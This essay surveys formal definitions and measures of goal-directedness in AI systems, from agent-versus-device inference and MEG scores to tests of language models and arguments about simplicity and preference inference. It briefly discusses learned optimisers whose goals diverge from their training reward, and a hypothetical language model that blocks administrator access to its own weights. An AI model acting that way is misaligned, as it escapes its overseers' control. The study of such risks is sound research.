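*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation lists how a system responds to its inputs. An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of the path unexplained. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" takes only a few words, while the neural network that proposes its moves is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat falls in between, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

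The observer works out how probable each kind of explanation made the behaviour. For an observer who starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations on the observer's list, and *D* is the same average for the device explanations. If *A* is 2% and *D* is 0.5%, the system is an agent with a probability of 80%.

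Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices on their list use rules that determine each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and sometimes make mistakes. Averaging over so many rules puts the devices at a disadvantage, because a rule that fits a path perfectly counts for little when so many others don't fit.

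| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as strong evidence of a goal, because that balloon is hard to reach. The random path shows a weakness in the method, which assumes that one of the two explanations is right. Neither predicts this path well, yet the method classifies the triangle as a device with a probability of 92%.

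The verdict also depends on which agents are on the list. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. For this path, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but favour the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one if agents may occasionally switch goals. The triangle that ran in circles looks like a device partly because "run in circles" was not among the four goals. The observer must also choose starting probabilities for the explanations, which raises the problem of description length again. Orseau and colleagues accept all this, and call their definition of agency "relative".

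### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They measure how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it pursues a particular goal than if we guess at random. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

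MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, *d* is the option it takes, *s* is what it observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy π, and the logarithms are natural. The maximum is over a set of model policies π′, which contains, for each achievable level of expected utility, the most random policy that reaches it. Because the set covers every level, a system can count as goal-directed without being good at reaching its goal. Choosing the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.

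Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. It gives a probability of 0.8 to what the mouse does on 80% of occasions and 0.2 to what it does on the rest, so its average log probability is

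0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and log 0.5 is −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success, but they note that one could give the mouse a negative score instead. Doubling the value of the cheese, or adding a constant to the value of every outcome, doesn't change the score.

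A constant utility function, such as the zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell, fits any behaviour but scores 0 on this measure. If every outcome is worth the same, all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random of them picks actions uniformly at random. The model therefore predicts behaviour no better than a random guess.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one top corner and tries to reach the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They gave each policy two scores, one for the reward it was meant to pursue and one for the best utility function a neural network could find. Both scores fell as the policy became more random, from 2.4 and 26.1 with 10% random moves to 0.008 and 0.09 with 90%.

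The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large, possibly because of how the measure models mistakes. Its model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the tested policies were as likely to move at random when beside the cliff as when far from it. If this explains the gap, the score depends on both the observer's choice of goal and the observer's assumptions about how an imperfect agent behaves.

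In a second experiment, the policies were optimal but the target varied in size:

| Squares in the target | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is generally weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The last column stays high because each policy headed for the nearest squares of the target, and would also have been optimal if only those squares had counted. In the first row, the neural network found a utility function that scored lower than the actual reward, so it probably missed a better one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can miss better utility functions, so a low score may mean only that nobody has tried the right goal.

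### When every utility function is a candidate

The score becomes trivial if utility may depend on the system's own actions. The twitching robot has two options at each of three steps. Shah's utility function makes left, right, left the only best sequence, so the set of model policies includes one that always produces that sequence. That policy predicts every twitch with certainty, so the robot scores 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08, the highest possible score for three choices between two options. A robot with any other fixed sequence would score the same under a utility function that makes its sequence the only best one.

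A robot that tosses a coin before each twitch scores 0 with any utility function. If we allow every utility function, the measure therefore reflects only how far a system is from random. McGregor and colleagues' theorem likewise only separates deterministic systems from random ones.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by letting the observer choose which variables the goal may concern, and leaving out the system's actions. If the goal may concern only where the robot ends up, and its twitches don't move it, the robot scores 0. But the chosen variables must not record the actions. If someone films the robot and the goal may concern the film, the robot can score 2.08 again, because a utility function can reward a film that shows left, right, left. This problem is serious for language models, since many of them produce only text. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a model's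 goal-directedness towards its own output would not be very insightful.

One theorem makes it easier to choose which variables to test. If a system affects next week only through what happens tomorrow, its highest score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its highest score for goals about next week. An observer who suspects a long-term plan can therefore look for signs of it in the near future. But for the same reason, the observer can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the system pursues tomorrow's outcomes for their own sake or as a means to later ones.

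### Changing what actions do

A system can also get a high score by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If we treat its size as a choice among small, medium and large, then the rock made the only choice that stops the water, and it gets the maximum MEG score for stopping it. Treating size as a choice is odd, but the MEG formula allows it. The paper raises the example against Orseau and colleagues, whose method is also based only on what a system actually does. It adds that if a system makes a single choice between two options, describing its behaviour by a goal can't be shorter than stating the choice.

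"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The test is therefore to change the world and see whether the system responds. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if we widened the pipe. A robot that only twitches left, right, left also fails, because it would go on twitching that way whatever its twitches did.

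In one example, a mouse stands between two squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so going right is best. Now we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough attempts to learn this. If it starts going left, it passes the test. The mouse must have the chance to learn because, if we secretly moved the cheese once, a mouse that went right would just be mistaken about where the cheese was.

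Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If we hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. But it still adapts to changes in where the cheese is, even if nothing further depends on getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure that labels each variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, one of which is that any agents always respond to a change in the best possible way. Without the assumptions, the procedure may find decisions where there are none.

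Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what we count as the system. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. An installed thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. A policy generally stops adapting when training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

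This distinction is less clear for language models. A model may read in its prompt that a button now deletes a file instead of saving it, and stop pressing the button without further training. It would pass the test by itself, at least for changes that someone can describe to it.

The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If we leave the cheese out of the model of the icy floor, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. A more realistic example is a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. If the model includes all the variables, the procedure finds two agents: an actor whose goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and a critic whose goal is to predict accurately. If the model includes only the actions, their effects and the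 reward, the procedure finds one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate at different levels of detail.

They reject a third description, which treats the critic as an agent but the actor as just part of the machinery. A standard analysis of that diagram falsely implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. An observer can therefore describe the system in more than one acceptable way, but can still describe it wrongly.

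MacDermott and colleagues criticise the procedure for making the observer decide what counts as an ordinary event and what counts as a change in how the world works. When a mouse sees the cheese on the left and goes left, we could describe the cheese's location as an event that the mouse observes or as a feature of the world that we have altered. The procedure finds an agent only under the second description, even though the mouse does the same thing in both. MEG gives the same score under either description. But it covers only the circumstances that the system normally meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the world and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by applying MEG to a system's behaviour under interventions, but leave this to future work.

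### Looking for a search

The tests so far don't examine the system's internals. Filan argues for doing so in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, out of worry that people might write code that contains an optimiser without realising it. For instance, a researcher might use reinforcement learning to find a neural network that earns a high reward, and get a network that itself chooses actions by how well they serve some other measure. That measure may match the reward closely during training but diverge from it later.

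To detect such a network, we need to know what an optimiser is. Filan argues against the definition that a system optimises for something if there is more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets this definition, because the water would spill if the cap were missing or replaced by a scrambled lump of plastic. But we wouldn't want to say that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle.

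The definition also excludes systems that it should include, as Filan argued in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use to question whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In a simple case, one robot keeps a room tidy while a second waits to take over if the first disappears. The room would be equally tidy without the first robot, so the definition excludes that robot even though it is working to keep the room tidy. Comparing the world with and without a system measures only the system's effect on the world, not how the system produces it. In a review of his original post, Filan said that it expresses a view that shapes his research, "that agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

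*Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, used the bottle cap to argue for defining optimisers by their internal workings. Its definition, as quoted in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, is that a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. On his podcast AXRP in 2021, Filan discussed the paper with Hubinger, including how a trained model's goals could differ from those its developers used to select it.

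Neither a bottle cap nor the twitching robot searches for anything. A traditional chess program does, because it generates possible moves, scores the resulting positions and picks the best move. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target, so it arguably represents an objective, but it doesn't search through alternatives. The definition therefore gives sensible answers when we already know how the system works.

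Defining an optimiser by its internal search is less useful for deciding what is dangerous. AlphaGo's move-proposing network plays at a high level even without the program's separate search through future positions. If the network has learned good responses to board positions and does no searching of its own, it is not an optimiser by this definition, although Orseau and colleagues use it as a clear example of a system we should explain by its goal. A torpedo that steers towards the loudest engine noise wouldn't count either.

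The problem of interpreting a computation also arises again when someone claims to have found a search inside a neural network. Under the conditions of Sutter's proof, an unrestricted translation map can match a network to an algorithm that gives the same outputs by listing and scoring options, even if the network does neither. The claim therefore needs a restricted map and evidence that the map predicts what the network will do on new inputs.

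### Training a detector

Another way to examine a system's internals is to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness, using systems we have reason to call goal-directed. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a ratio that compares two ways of producing a policy: picking one at random, or picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that is close to optimal for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it than the first.

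For example, the robot on the landing has four possible sequences of presses. Green then red leads to the kitchen, green twice leads to the garden, and the other two leave it on the landing. If it chooses at random, each sequence has a probability of 1/4. If we instead rank the three places at random, the kitchen comes first a third of the time, so the ratio for green then red is (1/3) / (1/4), or about 1.33. The landing also comes first a third of the time, but that third is split equally between two sequences, so each has a ratio of (1/6) / (1/4), or about 0.67.

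This avoids the original triviality objection because the measure depends on how large a share of rewards fit a policy, not on whether some reward does. But the observer still chooses what the rewards are assigned to. If we rank whole sequences of presses at random, each sequence comes first a quarter of the time, so every ratio is 1 and the measure can't distinguish between policies.

Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate the ratio in 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in its current state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that the classifiers rated as goal-directed tended to avoid staying in place and to keep more states reachable, as one would expect from Turner's results on power-seeking.

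Xu and Rivera then tried something similar with Llama-2-7B, a language model. They trained some copies to predict every token in solutions to maths problems, and others to predict only one random token in each solution. Training on one token was meant to resemble a rare reward, which in their small environments should favour policies that plan ahead. A classifier trained on the copies' activations could tell the two groups apart, and it still worked on copies trained with a different set of maths problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens in between. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy of over 70% for the copies trained on every token.

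The classifier had evidently detected how each copy was trained. It is much less clear that it had detected goal-directedness, since a model that learned from one word per solution isn't obviously more goal-directed than one that learned from every word. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the correct answers are hard to establish when definitions differ. A classifier can learn only the distinction in its examples, so it depends on the observer's judgement in choosing and labelling them.

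MacDermott and colleagues propose combining behaviour and internals more directly, by measuring how well a network's behaviour fits utility functions that take its own hidden activations as input. This might reveal a goal about something the network represents but the observer hadn't thought to measure. Utility functions over activations would need the same care as goals about actions, because activations may encode what the network is about to do, and a utility function could then reward the network for doing it.

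### Whether language models use their abilities

For a deployed language model, we often know what the goal is supposed to be, because someone wrote it in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue such a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

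The achievable result is what the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can therefore score 1 by trying hard, which is higher than a brilliant student would score without trying.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10%. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model could measure by having it estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks, using errors as large as the model's in that task, to predict the height of its towers. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

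They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built its towers without doing so.

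The scores differed from ordinary performance. In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height while the environment replaced 20% of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with text from Wikipedia. No model completed the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they built about as well as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building alone but no better than the others at the full task.

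Long prompts can make language models less accurate, but that doesn't fully explain these results. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill with one kind of tower.

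Everitt and colleagues fix the goal in advance, so no one can defend a model that builds a short tower by attributing a contrived goal to it. But their score measures goal-directedness only if the model does its best on the small tasks. A short program that measures every block exactly once, whatever the task, would do as well on the large task as its results on the small ones predict, so it would score 1. A model that is equally careless on both would also score 1. The observer also decides how to divide a task into steps. Several models that seemed fully goal-directed in one task fell short in others.

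The test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead. A model with a low score could still have strong goals other than the one in the prompt, and those are the goals that worry people most. The models tested were from early 2025, and the reasoning models among them often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

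### Missing cheese, black holes and fine distinctions

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are easier to answer than others.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching. They conclude that the definition behind MEG, unless qualified, makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it can't affect. But the formula gives this mouse a score of 0, as it does whenever a system has no influence over the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. However, the score measures evidence of goal-directedness,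 and 0 means that the mouse's behaviour provides none. Their reply would raise a problem only if the score compared the mouse with the best possible mouse. Even a mouse that badly wants cheese scores 0 in an empty grid, but we can test for that desire by adding cheese.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how we set up the model, since the mouse still makes choices that lead to different states. But if the goal is to end up in the black hole, the formula again gives a clear answer. The score is 0 whatever choices the model includes, because every policy achieves that goal equally well. The mouse could score more for the goal of entering the black hole from the left, but that is a different goal, and one that its behaviour does affect. The stone that craves cheese also scores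 0, because it has only one option and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the stone too, since moving the cheese makes no difference to what the stone does. Everitt and colleagues' formula can't score the stone at all, because the stone's random and achievable results are the same, so the formula would divide by zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism of looking for goals inside a system is partly experimental. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no common trace. The experiment doesn't establish this because, as they admit, a different classifier might have succeeded. Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which read activations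 instead of weights, did find a common trace, though perhaps not of a goal. Even so, a system's insides may not be enough to identify its goal. If a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow, nothing inside it represents cheese, and we need to know about its surroundings to say what it is looking for.

The objection about other agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's best move depends on which is true, and the first mouse's bluff depends on what the second will conclude. MacDermott and colleagues' examples leave out this mutual influence. Game theory can handle it, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They would rather place AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe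 how the systems behave, without first deciding what the systems' goals are.

None of the tests fully settles how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experiment can separate any two of these. If we swap the cheddar for brie and the mouse still comes, it didn't want only cheddar. But each experiment settles one distinction, and there is always a finer one. MEG can even be higher for the wrong goal. In CliffWorld, the policy for the four-square target scored 18.9 for the reward it was built to pursue and 35.4 for the best utility function found, because its route fitted a narrower goal better.

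Such distinctions can matter for safety. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. A model that blocks only intruders and one that blocks everyone behave identically until an authorised engineer tries to log in, so a test can distinguish them only if it includes such an attempt.

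## Whether simplicity can rule out contrived descriptions

Defenders of utility, computation and goals all object that contrived interpretations are too complicated. Shah's utility function has to list everything the robot does, the map in Sutter's proof has to store an answer for every swap, and whoever labels Putnam's rock has to work through the computation minute by minute. A penalty for complexity would exclude all three. But the penalty needs a measure of complexity, and observers who can choose any measure can still reach whatever verdict they want.

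### A waterfall that plays chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers how much work it takes to use an interpretation. His example is a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Each starting state of the water leads, by the laws of physics, to a different final state. We can label many starting states with chess positions, and label the final state each one leads to with a good move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall always produces a good move.

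Aaronson notes that to play chess using the waterfall, we would need a translator to turn the position on the board into a starting state of the water and then read a move from the final state. He thinks any translator would almost certainly have to work out the move by itself. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without consulting one, using similar time and memory. By contrast, a chess computer's translator only has to type in the position and read the screen, so it couldn't play without the computer.

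This test depends on how we describe the states of the water, though not on whether an interpretation seems natural. Aaronson acknowledges this in a footnote, noting that factoring a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors. He replies that if our description of the water already contains the solutions to chess problems, we are no longer describing only a waterfall. This reply is convincing for chess, but it relies on a judgement about which descriptions are reasonable.

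Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare the difficulty of two tasks. They might say that task A is at least as hard as task B if a fast translator could use answers to A to solve B. But if the translator can solve B without those answers, the comparison shows nothing about how hard A is. They therefore limit the translator, for example by giving it so little memory that it probably can't solve B on its own. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if a translator too weak to do either one can connect them. Linear maps pass this test on the equality task, because no linear function can determine whether two items are equal.

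The argument has less force for simple computations. For example, any translator that can relabel the states of a lamp can also do everything a NOT gate does. Complexity theory also mainly concerns how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is fixed, so on a strict reading the theory counts it as easy. Aaronson replies that such absurdly large constants are rare in practice.

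The AI risk researcher David Manheim applies the argument to the rock in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*. He replaces the rock with the whole numbers. If we match the first step of a computation to 1, the second to 2 and so on, the numbers run the computation as well as the rock does. But someone has to do the computation elsewhere to know which steps to list. Manheim thinks genuine cases of computation are different because the mapping is simple compared with the computation.

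A commenter objected that the list is passive, since the rock would behave the same way if nobody had written it. Manheim replied that the computation took place when someone made the list, even if that was long ago. He added that nerve signals take time to reach his fingers, but his fingers don't do his thinking. Another commenter said that Manheim had ruled out some interpretations without solving the general problem of how to interpret a computation objectively. Manheim conceded that "refuting" might be too strong a word.

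In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) agree with Aaronson that philosophers have neglected computational complexity. They think a program that consists of a huge table of answers is cheating, because its author has put all the computation into the table. But their example of a child multiplying 771 by 81 shows that this is a matter of degree. She works out most of the answer in steps, but remembers that 7 times 8 is 56. If she had memorised the products of all two- and three-digit numbers, she would only have to recall the answer. We can therefore ask how much of the computation a translator does, but there may be no exact point at which it does too much.

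### Goals that cost less than the behaviour

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar comparison to define goal-directed intelligence. An observer may attribute any utility function U and any beliefs to a system, but has to pay for both in bits. For each choice, the score is

*g* = C(π′) − C(U) − D,

where π′ is the cheapest policy that does at least as well as the system's own, according to U and the beliefs. C is the cost of a policy or utility function, and D measures how far the beliefs depart from a default that favours simple worlds. The system's goal-directed intelligence is the highest score that any choice of U and beliefs can achieve.

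Kosoy first thought that C had to include computing time and memory as well as description length. Otherwise "do whatever is best for U" might be a short description of even a brilliant strategy. She adds the logarithm of the time, so searching all 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits adds about as much to C as writing down the right one. She later found that description length alone is enough if the default beliefs are too complex for any program to compute.

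Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the goal of winning at chess, 300 to describe accurate beliefs about the game, and 1,000 to describe the simplest policy that plays as well as a certain program. The program then scores at least 600. Shah's utility function for the same program would score about zero, because it contains the policy and so takes about as many bits to describe. A utility function that values everything equally scores no better, because every policy does equally well under it, including very simple ones. If the observer invents a world that punishes every other way of playing, the beliefs take more bits to describe. The twitching robot scores about zero whatever goal and beliefs we attribute to it, because "left, right, left" is a very simple policy.

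*Goals and short descriptions* also compares the complexity of a goal with the size of the environment. A reward for leaving a maze only has to specify the exit, so the same short rule works in a maze of any size, while a list of the turns gets longer as the maze grows. However, "keep your right hand on the wall" is also short and gets you out of many large mazes. Kosoy's definition accounts for this by comparing the goal with the simplest policy that does as well, rather than with a list of turns.

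Kosoy's definition excludes the contrived goals without forbidding any utility function. It is hard to apply, because we rarely know the simplest policy that matches a system's performance. She lists how hard the score is to compute as an open problem. A high score also doesn't guarantee that only one goal fits. She conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, but later said that her formal version was probably false, though another version might work.

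### One policy, many sets of preferences

Kosoy offered that conjecture partly in opposition to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), who argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers can't use simplicity to work out what people want. Because people make mistakes, an observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy, from their behaviour. A pair fits a policy π if *p*(R) = π.

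Take a man who usually plays chess well but sometimes loses his queen by accident. All of these pairs predict exactly the same moves:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well, with some human lapses | Winning | He wants to win and sometimes makes mistakes |
| The reverse of the planner above | Losing | He wants to lose and is very bad at it |
| Picks the move with the highest reward | 1 for the move he makes, 0 for others | He never makes a mistake |
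| Picks the move with the lowest reward | −1 for the move he makes, 0 for others | He always does what he least wants |
| Makes his usual moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |

Every pair has to contain enough information to produce his policy, so including a copy of the policy doesn't necessarily make the last three pairs longer than the others. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long, and the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" takes 100 bits. Then no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction to a shorter pair would give a program for the policy that was under a million bits.

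We can also build each of the last three pairs by adding a short instruction to the program for the policy. The instruction for the zero reward is "ignore the reward and run this program". The instruction for the perfectly rational player is "give 1 point for whatever this program does, and pick the move with the most points". The player who does what he least wants needs two extra minus signs. If each addition takes at most 100 bits, all three pairs are within 200 bits of the shortest pair, a difference of 0.02%.

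Changing the signs in the same way turns the first pair into the second. We define the planner −*p* by −*p*(R) = *p*(−R), so giving it the reward −R produces *p*(R), the original policy. The description in which the man wants to win is therefore nearly the same length as the one in which he wants to lose, and if he wants to win, an AI that chose the second description would help him lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently. If Alice stays in, she may want to win his money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the two cards. These two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. We could tell from her internal reasoning whether she is relying on the odds or on Bob's manner,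 but only if we knew which parts of her brain represent each.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalizing slow computation. The perfectly rational pair looks slow because it runs the policy once for every possible move, but they show how to remove almost all of the extra time, and the pair with zero reward needs no extra time. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because one of the degenerate pairs has a trivial reward and the others have trivial planners. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes these pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

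They also conjecture that the description people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of each human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when someone asks the questions in a different order.

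Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Kosoy's definition seems to include one. If the chess player's goal is to lose, resigning at once is a very simple policy that does better than his own, so this goal gets a low score. The goal of winning therefore scores higher because the definition measures competence, not because winning is simpler than losing.

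A critic on LessWrong replied that the same argument would imply that physicists can't find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but we could also explain everything by taking the whole history of the universe as the initial condition and adding a law that does nothing. Physicists can still find the laws by looking for simple theories, so the critic saw no reason why the degenerate pairs should stop us from finding preferences. The critic added that the reasonable pair could be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, since the behaviour is complicated as well as the biases that produce it.

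Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict events, and that predicting a person is similar, but that dividing the predicted behaviour into desires and mistakes is a further step. He compared the reasonable pair to a compressed file containing two pictures, one of the behaviour and one of the biases. Unless the second picture follows easily from the first, the file must be larger than one containing only the first. The critic wasn't persuaded, but also suspected that simplicity is not enough, because the best theory of the brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

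The critic has a good case against the conjecture about length, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with plausible arguments but do not prove. The minus signs are harder to dismiss. A physicist can add two minus signs that cancel out without changing any prediction, and we can do the same with a planner and a reward as long as we keep them together. But someone who wants to help the chess player has to use the reward alone, and if its sign is wrong, they will help the player lose.

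### When the choice of language matters

A few extra bits can make an explanation much less probable, but the choice of language determines which explanation has them. Under a common rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the man is about 1,000 times more likely to want to win than to lose. In a language where the reversed planner is basic, the description in which he wants to win has the extra minus signs, so the same rule favors the explanation that he wants to lose.

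If P and Q are two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce a string *x* satisfy

|K_P(*x*) − K_Q(*x*)| ≤ *c*, for every *x*.

This is because we can run any Q program in P by first adding an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in Q. The same works in the other direction, and the constant *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. It doesn't depend on *x*, but it can be as large as we like if we choose the languages badly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that some language encodes the reasonable planner and reward as the single digit 0.

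The constant matters little when the difference in length is much larger. A language could have a one-word name for the randomly flickering lamp's million-second sequence, but its interpreter would have to contain the sequence, so the constant would be about a million bits and would cancel the saving. Someone who chose the language before the lamp ran would have needed extraordinary luck to include that name. In any fixed language, fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of that length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. Choosing the language first therefore prevents this kind of contrivance. It doesn't help with the chess player, because the descriptions of the two possible goals differ in length by only a few bits.

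Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the problem also affects ordinary predictions. In Aaronson's version, "grue" means green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are green before 2030 and blue afterwards". But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would state the first hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards" and the second as "all emeralds are grue".

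Aaronson calls this a "small-*n* effect". Someone who speaks the odd language can define "green" once and then reuse it, so the extra length becomes insignificant as a problem grows. He makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express. If one allows only shallow nesting of expressions, for instance, some of its descriptions may be exponentially longer. He also accepts that vocabulary can matter if all we want to predict is the colour of emeralds. He thinks the reason "green" fits the world better than "grue" has more to do with the world than with language.

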